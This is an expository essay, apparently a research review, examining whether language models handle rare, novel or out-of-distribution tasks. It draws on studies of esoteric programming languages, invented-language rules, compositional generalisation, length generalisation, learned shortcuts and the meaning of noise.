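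The type of mistake varied by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that the computer could read, but many of them did the wrong thing, for example because they moved to the wrong memory cell. In the other three languages, 70 to 100 per cent of its attempts failed before the program could start. When asked for a Whitespace program, models wrote visible characters, as programs usually contain, even when the prompt explicitly told them to use none.

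### Rarity or difficulty?

These languages are both rare and hard to write in, and either could explain the low scores. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge both causes. They call the exotic syntax more important when they introduce the benchmark, but later argue that scarcity mainly drives the results. They reason that difficulty alone doesn't produce such a collapse, because AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and made progress on open research questions, and models do well in Rust, a mainstream language with less training data than Python.

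This argument isn't very convincing, because a task can be hard in more than one way. A Brainfuck programmer has to keep track of every memory cell's contents and the current position on the tape, and skill at geometry is little help with that. The scores also don't follow the project counts. Befunge-98 has fewer tagged projects than Whitespace but the highest score of the five languages, while Whitespace is the only one in which no model solved anything. Sharma and Chopra group Befunge-98 with Brainfuck as relatively well represented and Whitespace with the scarcest languages, even though Befunge-98 is rarer than Whitespace by their own counts. Some property of the languages other than rarity must affect the scores.

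To separate the two causes, researchers could invent two small languages, A and B, and write an equally complete manual for each. They would train one model on many programs in A and few in B, train a second model the other way round, and then test both models in both languages with the manuals in the prompt. Comparing the two models on the same language would isolate the effect of rarity, because any inherent difficulty of the language would affect both. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of training would show how steeply accuracy falls as a language becomes rarer. Sharma and Chopra say that a fully causal claim would need a similar experiment, using a synthetic language of matched complexity and varying the model's exposure to it in training.

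The shift ciphers come closest to this comparison so far, although nobody assigned the frequencies of the shifts at random. A shift of 2 is hardly harder than a shift of 1 or 3, so rarity is a much better explanation of GPT-4's failure with a shift of 2 than of a failure in Whitespace.

### The same problems with an interpreter

Later results were very different. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. The agents could test their programs any number of times with the language's interpreter, the software that runs them, and then had three chances to pass the hidden tests. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. On the remaining four languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7 per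 cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9 per cent.

The two studies together show how far GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck depend on its working conditions:

| Conditions | Problems solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Documentation and three solved examples | 2 |
| Up to five attempts with feedback | 5 |
| Coding agent that must write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Coding agent free to work as it likes | 79 |

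The conditions differ in several ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one tool. It does show that the problems weren't beyond the model's ability.

In the last step in the table, the strongest agents mostly stopped writing Brainfuck directly and instead wrote Python programs that generated it. Nobody had told them to use this technique, which is called metaprogramming. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck and passed every test. In Python the agent can name a memory cell and reuse working arithmetic, whereas in Brainfuck it has to keep track of the cell's position and write out the arithmetic each time. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for GPT-5.4. With generators banned, Opus 4.6 solved 27 problems instead of 64.

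The agents therefore succeeded in large part by turning a rare task into a common one. This supports a modest form of the coverage argument, that training on common material lets a model work out rare material. But GPT-5.4 solved only 29 problems when it had to write Brainfuck directly, even with unlimited test runs, so the results don't support the premise that the model had already learned the rare material.

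Weaker agents did not manage the same conversion. Sharma and colleagues tried to help them in two ways. They first added written advice to the prompt: use a generator, build reusable parts, test them, and regenerate faulty parts instead of patching the output. Then they also supplied a small library of working Python code for building generators, without solutions to any of the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved:

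| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use the method once they had the code for it, but a correct description barely helped them. Haiku 4.5 couldn't use the code or the description. More test runs didn't help Haiku 4.5 either, though Opus 4.6 improved as it got more of them.

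Agents with similar scores on common tasks can also differ widely on rare ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to widely used Python projects, the six agents in the study scored between 73.0 and 79.6 per cent. On the four strange languages, their average scores ranged from 11.3 to 99.7 per cent. Haiku 4.5 was less than 7 points behind Opus 4.6 on the Python repairs but more than 60 points behind it on the languages. If a full description made rare tasks as easy as common ones, we would expect the agents' ranking and the gaps between them to be similar on both. The difficulty of the languages again complicates the comparison, but an agent's score on the familiar tasks was still a poor guide to its score on the unfamiliar ones.

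### Rules for invented languages

Brainfuck appears in training data, though rarely. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, made up rules that can hardly have been in any model's training data. They described fictional languages in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and ran five models 50 times on each rule. They also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in a handful of unrelated places. The search can't prove that no model was trained on the rules, particularly as some companies keep their training data secret, but it makes simple recall very unlikely.

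In one group of prompts, Zimmerman and colleagues listed pairs of letters that are very rare in English. A model that merely echoes its prompt should produce those pairs whatever the prompt asks for. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a story in a new language built from the pairs, those pairs made up a median of 57 per cent of all letter pairs in its output. When they listed the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, the figure was 0.2 per cent. GPT-4o was clearly responding to what the instructions meant. Llama, the only model in the study without further training to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two requests.

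In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the models were also told that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, they all chose less closely related verbs, even though neighbouring verbs in English text are usually related.

The hardest tasks were translations from one invented language into another. In the first, the model had to follow about 15 rules at once. One was that the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in one language and the future in the other. All five models came closer to the answer key than random strings did. The second translation had about 17 rules, and its output consisted mainly of digits and punctuation marks with new meanings. No character of the correct answer appeared in the prompt. Most of the models failed this second task. Median similarity to the answer key, on a scale from 0 to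 1, was 0.65 for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning switched on, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for Llama and for OLMo, an open research model.

The number of rules probably explains only part of the low scores. For most of the models, writing a story in rare letter pairs was harder than adding the extra verbs, even though it had fewer requirements. The best predictor of a low score was whether the output had to avoid ordinary English. Zimmerman and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because they scored the tasks in different ways and tested only five models. The finding is consistent with the Whitespace results, where the models also had to produce text that looked nothing like its usual form.

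The researchers also defined "following the rules" generously, counting any systematic movement in the right direction as success, because they wanted to refute the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns. Qwen with reasoning sometimes produced a perfect translation, which is good evidence against that claim. A user who needs a correct translation every time would judge the same results more harshly.

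### How much a description repairs

A supporter of the coverage argument can reply that all these comparisons look for the knowledge in the wrong place. The training data need not contain the task if the prompt does. Let x be a request, y the right answer and d a description of the task. The model may give y almost no probability after x alone, but a high probability after x and d together:

P(y | x) ≈ 0, but P(y | x, d) ≈ 1.

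A model that has never learned the old surveyors' units cannot convert 3 chains and 25 links to feet. If the prompt adds that a chain is 66 feet and contains 100 links, the model only has to calculate 3.25 × 66 = 214.5. The whole prompt may be as rare as before, so the density ratio is still enormous, but reading a definition and multiplying two numbers are both common in training.

This reply accounts for the invented languages, since some models could apply rules that existed only in the prompt. It also captures a real difference between tasks with stated rules and tasks with hidden ones, such as the text adventures in which Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) had models work out the rules from records of earlier games.

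But the reply holds only if the model can carry out the instructions once it has them. It almost certainly can for the surveyors' question, but GPT-4 couldn't reliably move letters back two places, even though it had learned the alphabet and, on a separate test, spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 words correctly. An abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* concludes more generally that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not teach it anything new. This describes the scores in Whitespace and Unlambda well, but it is too strong as a claim about all prompts, given the results with the invented languages.

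The reply also needs a limit on what counts as a description. If every failure means that the prompt was not specific enough, no experiment can count against the reply. The library that raised Sonnet 4.6 from 12 solved problems to 64 was a large part of the work, not a fuller description of the task. A description can reasonably be called complete if a competent person could do the task from it alone. The documentation in *EsoLang-Bench* roughly meets this standard, because one of its authors wrote correct programs for most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter.

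That author did have the interpreter, however, and few people could write a long Brainfuck program correctly without running it. A model's failure without an interpreter therefore shouldn't count against the coverage argument. With one, GPT-5.4 solved nearly everything, so for the strongest agents a full description and a way to test their work can make up for a great deal of rarity. For weaker agents these often weren't enough, even though they had the same problems, the same interpreter and respectable scores in Python. The premise that a model has learned whatever has some probability in its training data therefore doesn't hold for all models. A description can specify what the right answer depends on, but whether a model can produce that answer varies with the model, its tools and how much the output differs from familiar text.

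## New combinations and longer problems built from familiar parts

The fnurzle question was new only in how it combined familiar words, and the same is true of almost every request a chatbot receives. Suppose that requests vary in 20 respects, such as topic, tone and the reader's age, with 50 options for each. That gives 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, combinations, and no training text can contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Supporters of the coverage argument therefore can't assume that a given combination appeared in the training text, so they must assume that the model handles new combinations as well as it handles familiar parts. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations compositional generalisation.

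### The systematicity dispute

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks fail to explain a basic feature of human thought, which they called systematicity. For example, anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system that stores the sentence as a relation between three terms can rearrange the terms. A neural network may instead represent the whole sentence as one pattern of activity, and then nothing guarantees that it can represent the rearranged version. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might still behave systematically, and the coverage argument requires only that behaviour, not an explanation of it.

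In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks could handle new combinations of familiar parts. They used a small artificial language called SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. Networks did very well when the test commands were a random sample of all commands. But when the training data included "jump" only by itself, and other verbs in every kind of phrase, the networks nearly always failed on commands like "jump twice".

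In 2023 Lake and Baroni proposed a possible remedy, meta-learning for compositionality, in *Nature*. They trained a transformer on many tiny invented languages instead of one. Each language has four words for coloured discs and three for operations on them. The network receives a few example phrases with their meanings, followed by a query. One colour word appears only by itself in the examples, as "jump" had done, and the query combines it with the operations. Lake and Baroni described their best model as perfectly systematic and concluded that they had met the 1988 challenge.

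Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested that model on slightly different queries. In the main test language, "surround" puts one colour on both sides of another, "after" swaps what comes before it with what follows, and "thrice" repeats a colour three times. "Red surround blue after blue thrice" therefore means blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. When blue was the colour the examples showed only by itself, the model could interpret "blue surround blue after blue thrice". When the first word was changed to "red", it gave the intended meaning in only 46 per cent of cases across all ways of matching words to colours. Another 24 per cent of its answers fit a different grouping of the phrase, and the rest fit no reading. Shuffling the examples raised the share of intended answers from 46 to 64 per cent.

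Accuracy also depended on which colour was held back, although this should make no difference. It was 62 per cent for green and 16 per cent for yellow. Of 100 randomly generated queries, the model answered 51 correctly under every matching of words to colours and 25 incorrectly under every matching.

The operations in the original training produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions and found that the model could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once, which only means leaving it unchanged. It failed outside this range even when the prompt contained the answer for it to copy. They then trained a new model without any operations that produced four discs, and it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times.

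The missing four is the hardest of these results for a supporter to dismiss, because it has training data on both sides, like the lake in the island picture. However, the model had a small fixed vocabulary and was trained only on this task. Goodale and Mascarenhas also did not test people on the new queries, though they strongly suspect that people would do better.

### Practising on too few combinations

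Current language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a process called chain-of-thought reasoning. This should help with new combinations, because each step can then be familiar. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using models they trained from scratch so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

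Their problems apply two operations in turn to a short string of letters. "Replace" is the shift cipher with a shift of 13, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. "Move" takes the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. The model has to write down the intermediate string, the remaining operation and the final answer. On combinations from training, the models got everything right. The table shows what happened with combinations that they had not practised:

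| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Move–move, replace–move, move–replace | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the written steps looked right, but the answer was for a different combination, one seen in training. In the last row, the models applied the operations in the order used in training and got the right answer, because replacing and moving give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues then added a third operation for which the order does matter. Models trained with it in one order solved no problems that required the other order.

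Changing the length was just as damaging. Models trained only on four-letter strings solved no problems with three or five letters. One model returned four letters when given five.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is too limited to support their conclusion that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Two operations give only four ordered pairs, and the models were trained on at most three of them. A list of three special cases fits such data as well as the general rule "do the first operation, then the second", so training did little to favour the rule. The prompts also referred to the operations by codes and never explained them in words, whereas the coverage argument is about situations that somebody has described.

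Further training quickly repaired the failures, even though the missing combination made up only about 0.015 per cent of the data. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly enlarges the range of familiar problems. But so few examples would hardly have been enough unless the models already had most of the necessary ability.

### New maps and longer routes

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, gave their models much more varied training. The task was to find the shortest route between two places on a grid with some connections blocked. The model reads the two place names and writes a string of compass directions, and the answer counts as correct only if no shorter route exists. The abstract of *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving* describes a similar test and gives the analogy of a person who has learned to walk the shortest routes in New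 York and can do the same in Paris when given a map.

The models first trained on random walks on all the maps, from which they could learn which places are connected. They then practised shortest routes on one map. They found a shortest route on the other maps more than 90 per cent of the time, as long as the route was no longer than those in training. The other maps were partly familiar from the random walks, but no training example had shown a shortest route on them.

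This result is good evidence for the coverage argument. The models learned the layout of the maps from one dataset and the task from another, and could combine the two. A supporter of the argument would expect a chatbot to combine what it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning in the same way.

Longer routes were another matter. The models solved 77 per cent of routes with 21 to 30 steps, which were already longer than any in training, and 53 per cent of those with 31 to 40. A long route might fail simply because it contains more pieces that could go wrong. To check this, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two pieces of familiar length and gave the model each piece as a separate problem. The success rate on long routes then splits into two terms:

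P(long) = P(long | both pieces) · P(both pieces) + P(long, but not both pieces).

For routes of 31 to 40 steps this is 0.589 × 0.796 + 0.061 ≈ 0.53. When the model could solve both pieces separately, it solved the whole route only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the shorter group. If that rate had stayed at 81 per cent, the success rate on the longer group would have been 0.811 × 0.796 + 0.061 ≈ 0.71. Failures on the pieces therefore explain only about 7 of the 24 percentage points lost between the two groups, and most of the loss came from routes whose pieces the model could solve.

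Under the premise about recombination, this shouldn't happen. If B lies on a shortest route from A to C, anyone who can find the shortest routes from A to B and from B to C has everything needed for the whole journey. However, the models had to write the route straight away and could not first choose a halfway point or check their work.

### What helped with the longer routes

Tong and colleagues tried to improve results on routes of 30 steps by adding routes of other lengths to the training data. Routes of 32 or 34 steps, making up about 1 per cent of the data, raised success to nearly 90 per cent. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even at 12 per cent of the data, and routes of 80 steps made the results worse. Models apparently need examples at least as long as the problems they will face, but not much longer.

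Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct route, did no better than the best result from ordinary fine-tuning. It was more stable, however, because the models got worse with prolonged fine-tuning but not with prolonged reinforcement learning. Tong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps most when a good answer is hard to produce but easy to check, whereas here producing one is nearly as easy as checking it. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports more encouraging results for models that take images as well as text. After reinforcement learning, these models had some success on routes longer than those in training, while fine-tuning helped much less.

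Letting the model try ten times and keeping the shortest route that looked valid improved the scores at every length. Success still fell with route length about as quickly as it did with a single attempt, so the extra attempts made up for some failures without removing their cause.

Success on new maps depended heavily on the choice of training questions. With a small, fixed number of training examples, models reached 94 per cent success on new maps when every example was a different question, and 82 per cent when there were fewer questions with 32 solutions each. Including more places in the questions also helped, until success levelled off near 90 per cent once the questions covered about 64 per cent of the places on the training map, provided that each starting point came with at least four destinations. Adding destinations did not make up for covering few places.

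Tong and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, on school-style mathematics problems. On one category of problems, its accuracy was 70 per cent before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on problems that used as many different sets of operations as possible raised accuracy to 82 per cent. Using more problems for each of fewer sets raised it to 74 per cent, and using ten solutions per problem raised it to 72 per cent.

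### Long chains of steps

There is a simple reason to expect trouble with length. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, independently of the other steps, then it completes L steps correctly with probability

(1 − ε)^L ≈ e^(−εL).

With a per-step error rate of ε = 0.001, a model solves a 9-step problem about 99 per cent of the time. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs between pegs one disc at a time, takes 2^N − 1 moves for N discs. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, so at the same error rate the model solves the puzzle about 36 per cent of the time.

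In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues use this formula to help explain their results on four puzzles. They trained two small transformers on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. On Block World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the better model solved 97 per cent of held-out puzzles of familiar size and 81 per cent of the larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi and two other puzzles, success on the larger sizes was at or near zero.

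Compounding errors can't be the whole explanation, though. The models already failed at the Tower of Hanoi with two discs, which takes three moves. They also solved no river-crossing puzzles, although the larger ones in the data need only six or seven moves on average. Mannem and colleagues explain that failure better. The model must check everyone on both banks to tell whether a crossing is allowed, whereas a block can move if nothing is on top of it. Since the models hardly ever solved the other three puzzles even at familiar sizes, only Block World tests how well ability carries over to larger problems, and there it carried over fairly well.

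*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) gives another explanation for why recurrent models fail on long inputs. These models read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it, called a state. In this explanation, they fail because long inputs produce states that never arose in training. Simple changes to training that expose models to more states can fix this. On this account, the state may be unfamiliar even when every word of the text is familiar. The coverage argument misses this because it considers only the input.

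A larger or deeper network doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *PAR* (2026), models learned to keep track of five objects through up to 16 rearrangements. They could not handle chains twice as long, even when the network's core was made four times deeper or a recurrent version ran for more iterations. Qwen2.5 models with up to seven billion parameters stayed close to chance on chains 16 times the training length. The paper's remedy is to train the model on its progress at intermediate points, so that each round of computation corresponds to a definite part of the problem.

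### Shortcuts that fit the training data

A model may also fail because it has learned a shortcut, a rule that works throughout the training data and nowhere else. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) analyses how this can happen even when the model can represent the correct rule.

They imagine a learner that considers every rule consistent with its training data and picks the one with the shortest description. This is an idealised form of simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards simple solutions. Suppose that the correct rule takes k bits to describe and that the learner has seen n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the chosen rule on new examples from the same distribution is at most

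(k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.7 per cent. The number of other rules the learner could have chosen has little effect, because making a finite set of candidate rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits.

The guarantee holds only for the training distribution, and the chosen rule may be wrong. Suppose every problem ends with "give the last digit of the result", and all results in training are below 10. "Copy the result" then fits the data perfectly and is shorter than a rule for finding the last digit, so the learner selects it. When the result of a later problem is 16, the learner answers 16 instead of 6. As with the curve fitted only to positive numbers, more data of the same kind would not help.

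Yang and colleagues apply this to two ways of solving a problem that contains subproblems. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes everything in one text and can use all of it at each step. A recursive language model works on each subproblem in a new text and returns only the answer to the main one. For example, suppose the problem is "double 2, square the result and add 1", keeping only the last digit at every stage. The model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 6 and adds 1 to get 7. When a recursive model does the squaring, its input is only "square 4". A chain-of-thought model can also use clues from elsewhere in the text, such as an earlier number that happened to equal the final answer in every training example.

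The extra text does little harm on the training distribution. Yang and colleagues prove that an ordinary transformer can imitate the recursive one with only slightly more depth and a constant factor more parameters, so it can represent the correct rule. But its bias toward simple solutions may lead it to learn a shortcut that depends on the surrounding text. They prove that such a model can solve every complete problem from the training distribution and still fail when given one of the subproblems alone. In their experiments, the ordinary model's accuracy collapsed on chains slightly longer than those in training, while the recursive model remained accurate on much longer chains.

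Real networks don't literally search for the shortest rule, so the theory shows how failure can occur but not how often. It does rule out one inference in the coverage argument, that if the training data contain every part of a problem and the network can represent the right way to combine them, training will produce it.

Isolating subproblems prevents shortcuts that depend on surrounding text, but a model may still use others. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studied transformers that run the same layers repeatedly and found that some correct answers to longer problems did not come from the intended steps. Correct answers to longer problems are therefore not conclusive evidence that a model has learned the general rule.

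### Combining mathematical skills

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests three kinds of novelty with mathematics problems generated from templates. Exploratory problems are harder versions of familiar ones, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on 8-sided ones. Compositional problems require two skills that the model has practised separately. Transformative problems look familiar, but the usual method fails or becomes impractically long.

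In one compositional problem, a solver that has practiced finding common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first polynomial equals (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. The solver has to see that polynomials can have common factors, as whole numbers can. Neither kind of practice problem requires that step, so the task involves more than using one skill after the other.

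Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test. Accuracy often improved on the exploratory tests. On "who owns the zebra?" logic puzzles, the model started at 30 per cent and gained 61 percentage points on familiar difficulty levels and 53 on a harder one. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The benefit could disappear at higher levels. Accuracy on the hardest common-divisor problems stayed at 3 per cent, even when training included every level below them.

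Combining skills was much harder. After training, the model often scored above 69 per cent on the separate skills, but its accuracy on problems that needed two of them together usually rose by 6 points or less. It did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots. The largest gain for any pair was 15 points, and most of it disappeared when the researchers replaced the two skills with related ones.

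Accuracy on the transformative problems usually stayed near zero. In one family, the model solved 70 per cent of them before training, and training on the conventional method lowered this by 30 points, apparently because it strengthened a method that did not suit those problems. This suggests that practice on the parts can sometimes make a model worse at solving new problems.

### Which combinations carry over

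The experiments used different models and tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the kind of novelty made a large difference:

| What was new | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The items, in a familiar kind of problem | Shortest routes on another map | Over 90% correct |
| The sequence of operations | Move–move, after practice on the other three pairs | 0.01% correct |
| The number of steps | Routes of 31 to 40 steps | 53% correct |
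| The interaction of two skills | Common divisors of polynomials | No improvement from practising each skill |
| The method | Problems on which the practised method fails | Usually near 0% |

The first row differs from the others because the training data varied the feature that was new in the test. The route models were trained on many different pairs of places, so a separate rule for each pair would have been far longer than a general rule for finding short routes. But their training did not favor a rule that works at any length over one that works up to 20 steps. The letter models' training did even less to favor separating the first operation from the second.

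This suggests a narrower premise, that models recombine familiar parts well if their training varied enough in the relevant way. It explains most of the results in the table, but not the model that could not learn to repeat a colour four times. The general premise, that models handle combinations as well as they handle the parts, is false.

Human writing varies in far more ways than any of these data sets. That may be why large language models so easily handle a familiar kind of request on a new topic, such as a sonnet about a tax return. This gives less reason to expect them to handle a month of unsupervised work, because few training examples are nearly that long.

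### From small models to large ones

Zhao and colleagues offer two replies to a supporter who objects that small models trained on letters and grids have little in common with a modern chatbot. First, models of up to three billion parameters, trained from scratch on the same kind of data, failed in the same ways as tiny ones. Second, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the letter problems. Both scored 100 per cent on the practised combinations, but on new ones LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5 per cent and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01 per cent.

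The second reply is weaker than it looks, because the fine-tuning may have reduced the model's earlier flexibility. It ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples of a very narrow kind. A fairer test would give the original model a plain description of the two operations and ask it to apply them.

OMEGA has more direct evidence, because Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025 that could reason at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. The models did well on easy versions of the problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero as the problems became more complex, even though the solutions still fit within their output limits. On one type of counting problem, 32 attempts per question produced no correct answers at the sixth level of difficulty. A standard algorithm can solve an example from that level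 by tracking only 36 intermediate results.

Sun and colleagues examined one type of problem closely. As these problems became harder, DeepSeek-R1 spent a smaller share of its failed attempts on calculation, down from about 65 per cent to below 40, and a larger share on guesses about the answer. The calculations it did carry out were, if anything, more accurate. Arithmetic slips were not the main cause of failure on these problems, and the model seems to have abandoned a method it could execute.

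These models are more than a year old, and none of the experiments described here includes a leading model from 2026. The decline with length that *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (2024) found in GPT-4 on shortest-path problems is older still. There is also counterevidence, such as Qwen's occasional perfect translations between invented languages. The level of complexity at which models fail has therefore probably risen since early 2025, but these studies can't show how far.

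Tools change the problem more than model size does. An agent that can run code can use a standard route-finding program, which works as well for 40 steps as for 20, instead of writing out the route one direction at a time. GPT-5.4 avoided the difficulty of Brainfuck in much the same way. The agent still has to combine familiar parts, but the combination is now a short program that it can test. This works when the rules are exact enough to program, but it helps much less with a task like running a company for a month, where each decision affects later ones and no interpreter can check the result.

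## Whether what lies outside the data is noise

The failures on long routes and new combinations all occurred on tasks that somebody could describe. Under the coverage argument, inputs that nobody can describe are noise, so a model's reaction to them does not matter. Whether that is right depends on what "noise" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of noise

- **Randomness in the right answer.** Someone who knows everything about a fair coin still cannot say how the next toss will land.
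- **Variation that carries no information.** The input changes but the right answer does not. A photograph of a dog may be slightly grainier than another, and both show a dog.
- **Errors without a pattern.** A model's mistakes scatter in all directions, so they tend to cancel out over many attempts.

The first meaning has an exact form. If a model f predicts a number y and its loss is the squared error, then

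E[(y − f(x))²] = E[Var(y | x)] + E[(f(x) − E[y | x])²].

The first term on the right is the spread of the answers for a given input, which no model can reduce. The second is the avoidable error. For a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the first term is 0.25, and a model that always predicts 0.5 has no avoidable error. Training text is full of coin tosses, lottery draws and football results, so this kind of noise doesn't separate the inside of the distribution from the outside and doesn't help the coverage argument.

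For the second meaning, divide the input into a part x that people can describe and a remainder z. The remainder is noise if

P(y | x, z) = P(y | x),

that is, if knowing z tells nobody anything further about the right answer. The coverage argument needs this to hold for every z that resists description. It also needs the model to ignore z, which does not follow, because the equation is about right answers and not about what a network has learned to respond to.

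A supporter who dismisses a failure as a fluke is using the third meaning. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40 per cent of attempts and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets 6 per cent, and the most common answer over many attempts will almost certainly be the right one. If the other 60 per cent all fall on the same wrong answer, more attempts only make that answer look more certain.

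### Random strings and glitch tokens

Random strings best support the premise. If a fair ten-sided die generates a string of digits, any guess at the next digit has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and no amount of training data would improve on that.

Solomonoff's theory, which measures a description by the length of a program, also gives "nobody can describe it" an exact meaning for such strings. There are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one in 2^c of all n-bit strings have a description that saves more than c bits. With c = 10, that is less than 0.1 per cent. Almost all strings therefore have no description much shorter than themselves, and it is hard to see what a model could have learned about them in advance.

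Even so, a random string can be part of a sensible request. Someone may ask a chatbot to copy a 40-character serial number into a form. Nothing predicts the characters, but only an exact copy is correct. The 1,700 transoms are the opposite case, because they are easy to describe but contain no request.

Glitch tokens are defective vocabulary entries that hardly ever occur in training. They can arise when developers build the vocabulary from one version of the data and train the model on another that lacks the texts where those tokens appeared. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which start out random and change during training. If a token never appears, its numbers stay more or less random, and prompts containing it can make the model behave very strangely.

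John David Pressman, a commentator on machine learning, argued in an online discussion that this is an ordinary software fault and reveals nothing about what the network learned. By his account, an oversight let an arbitrary input through, and the network had not learned anything strange about the token. Pressman expects a limited number of such cases and considers neural networks' representations fairly robust otherwise. He pointed out that later parts of a network can correct for damage to earlier parts, and that adding random noise to a language model's word representations can produce a better model in general.

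Pressman's diagnosis of glitch tokens is convincing, and it suggests an easy repair, either removing the token from the vocabulary or training the model on it. It gives less support to the strong version of the coverage argument, because Pressman himself called a glitch token essentially an out-of-distribution input, so he was explaining a member of the category without denying that the category exists. The tokens are also not noise to people. The best-known one, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is a legible name to anyone who has heard of the Pokémon games, and was arbitrary only as an input to the network.

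The gibberish that attackers append to prompts looks random, but they keep a particular string because it changes what the model does. The right response may well be the same with or without the string, which would make it noise in the second sense, but a model that responds differently has not treated it as noise. Pressman considers such vulnerability a poor guide to a model's general robustness. That is reasonable as a point about average performance, but the vulnerability still matters for any system that people have a reason to attack.

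### Errors far from the data

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's predictions outside its training data often drift towards a single value, whereas they should scatter if the errors there had no pattern. They trained networks on eight data sets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on less familiar material, such as sketches of objects that appeared only as photographs in the training data. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' predictions were to that single value.

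The constant is usually close to the best answer available to someone who has to reply without looking at the input. In symbols, it is the value of f that minimises

(1/n) · Σ L(f, yᵢ)

over the training answers yᵢ. With squared error this is their average. For a classifier it is the frequency of each class, so a network trained on X-rays of which 95 per cent were healthy would drift towards "healthy, with 95 per cent probability".

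Kang and colleagues also offer a mechanism. Each layer of a network multiplies its representation of the input by a matrix of weights, then adds constants. Training tunes the weights to the directions in which training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with those directions, so the product is smaller, and it shrinks further from layer to layer until the constants largely determine the output. In the networks they examined, the constants alone produced something close to the best uninformed answer.

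Engineers can make use of this. In one experiment the networks learned to predict a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, naming a class blindly earns

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

on average, so a network that drifts towards the best uninformed answer will decline. Others have used the accompanying fall in confidence to detect unusual inputs.

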